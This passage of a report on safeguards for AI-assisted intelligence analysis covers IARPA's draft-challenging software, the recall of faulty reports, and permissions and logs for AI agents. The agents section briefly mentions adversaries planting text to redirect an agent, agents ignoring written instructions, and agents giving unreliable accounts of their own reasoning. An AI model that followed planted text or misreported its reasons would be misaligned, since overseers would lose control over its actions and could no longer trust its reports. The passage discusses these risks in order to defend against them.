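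IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* cites the Curveball case as an example of what the programme should prevent. Analysts discounted or ignored evidence against his account, and software could have shown them that evidence again. But some officers who doubted him did not get their concerns into the reports that analysts read, and software can't retrieve concerns that nobody wrote down.

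GovCon Wire's *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* describes the tests planned for the programme's three phases. Each phase has several rounds of about 20 problems, and each problem consists of a question and a draft report. One round would give only a rough estimate of how often the software improves a draft. If it improved 15 of 20, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. IARPA does not appear to have published the results.

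A tool like this works best if it searches separately from the software that wrote the draft, so the two are less likely to miss the same document. Analysts would also need time to read its suggestions, and they would soon learn to ignore the tool if it gave them a long list of weak ones.

### Withdrawing a faulty report

Some errors will get past every check, so an agency needs a way to withdraw a report. Intelligence officers call this a recall (unrelated to a detector's recall rate). The agency has to reach everyone who received the report, explain what was wrong, and correct every later product that relied on it.

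The 2005 presidential commission that investigated Curveball found a similar failure involving another Iraqi source. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that this source had made up his information about mobile laboratories, but it did not withdraw his earlier reporting. His claims still appeared in the main US intelligence estimate on Iraq that October and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February.

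Software could do much of the tedious work of tracing and correcting errors. If 12 reports cite a faulty report and three more cite each of those 12, the agency has 48 products to check, and a program with good provenance records could list them in seconds. It could also remove a false detection from every map that displays it. If NGA's label for machine-generated products also gave the model's version, it would help readers identify products that might share the fault.

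Withdrawing a product comes too late for an official who has already acted on it, and an agency may be reluctant to publicize its mistakes. The dispute over the CIA's 19 withdrawn or revised products also shows the danger that leaders may use withdrawal to suppress work they dislike. A public or congressional record of the reason for each withdrawal would make such suppression harder.

### Limits on agents

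Checking finished text is not enough for AI agents, because they can act before there is any text to check. Palmieri and colleagues describe a common design in which an agent decides what to do next, uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats. An agent that misreads a document at the third step may spend the next twenty following a false lead. An adversary could also plant text in a document to redirect the agent for its own purposes.

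Permissions limit the damage an agent's errors can do. An agent might be able to search an archive and draft a report but have no access to the program that sends reports out. A person would have to approve any search about an American or any order that redirects a satellite. The computer system itself should enforce these limits, because an agent may fail to follow written instructions.

Palmieri and colleagues note that when an investigator uses a commercial AI service, the questions pass through an outside company's computers. A series of questions about one railway yard could reveal what the agency is interested in. The agency can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, but that model may be weaker.

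A log of every document the agent opened, every search it ran and every message it sent lets investigators reconstruct what happened. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Investigators should not rely on the agent's own account of its reasons, which the practitioners in The Cipher Brief also consider unreliable. A busy agent could produce thousands of entries an hour, so people will need automatic alerts for unusual actions, and those alerts will miss some of them and raise false alarms.

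### Which practices agencies are known to use

Agencies have disclosed more about approving models and withdrawing reports than about measuring what their software misses. They may do more of this measurement in secret, particularly since an adversary could exploit a published list of weaknesses.

| Practice | Public evidence from intelligence agencies |
|---|---|
| Accrediting models | In use at NGA, at least as a pilot |
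| Withdrawing faulty products | In use for reports by people, with no public case of a machine-written one |
| Tracing statements to sources | US rules require citations in finished analysis, but a record of every machine step is only a proposal |
| Keeping unread data | In use, though it is unclear how often agencies search it again with newer models |
| Tiered review | NGA's directors support the principle, without published rules |
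| Software that challenges drafts | A research programme, with no public evidence of everyday use |
| Limits and logs for agents | The CIA has described its plans for agents but not the limits on them |
| Elusion tests | Established in legal work, only a proposal here |
| Planted items | Established in airport screening, only a proposal here |
| A second, differently built model | Tested in medicine, only a proposal here |
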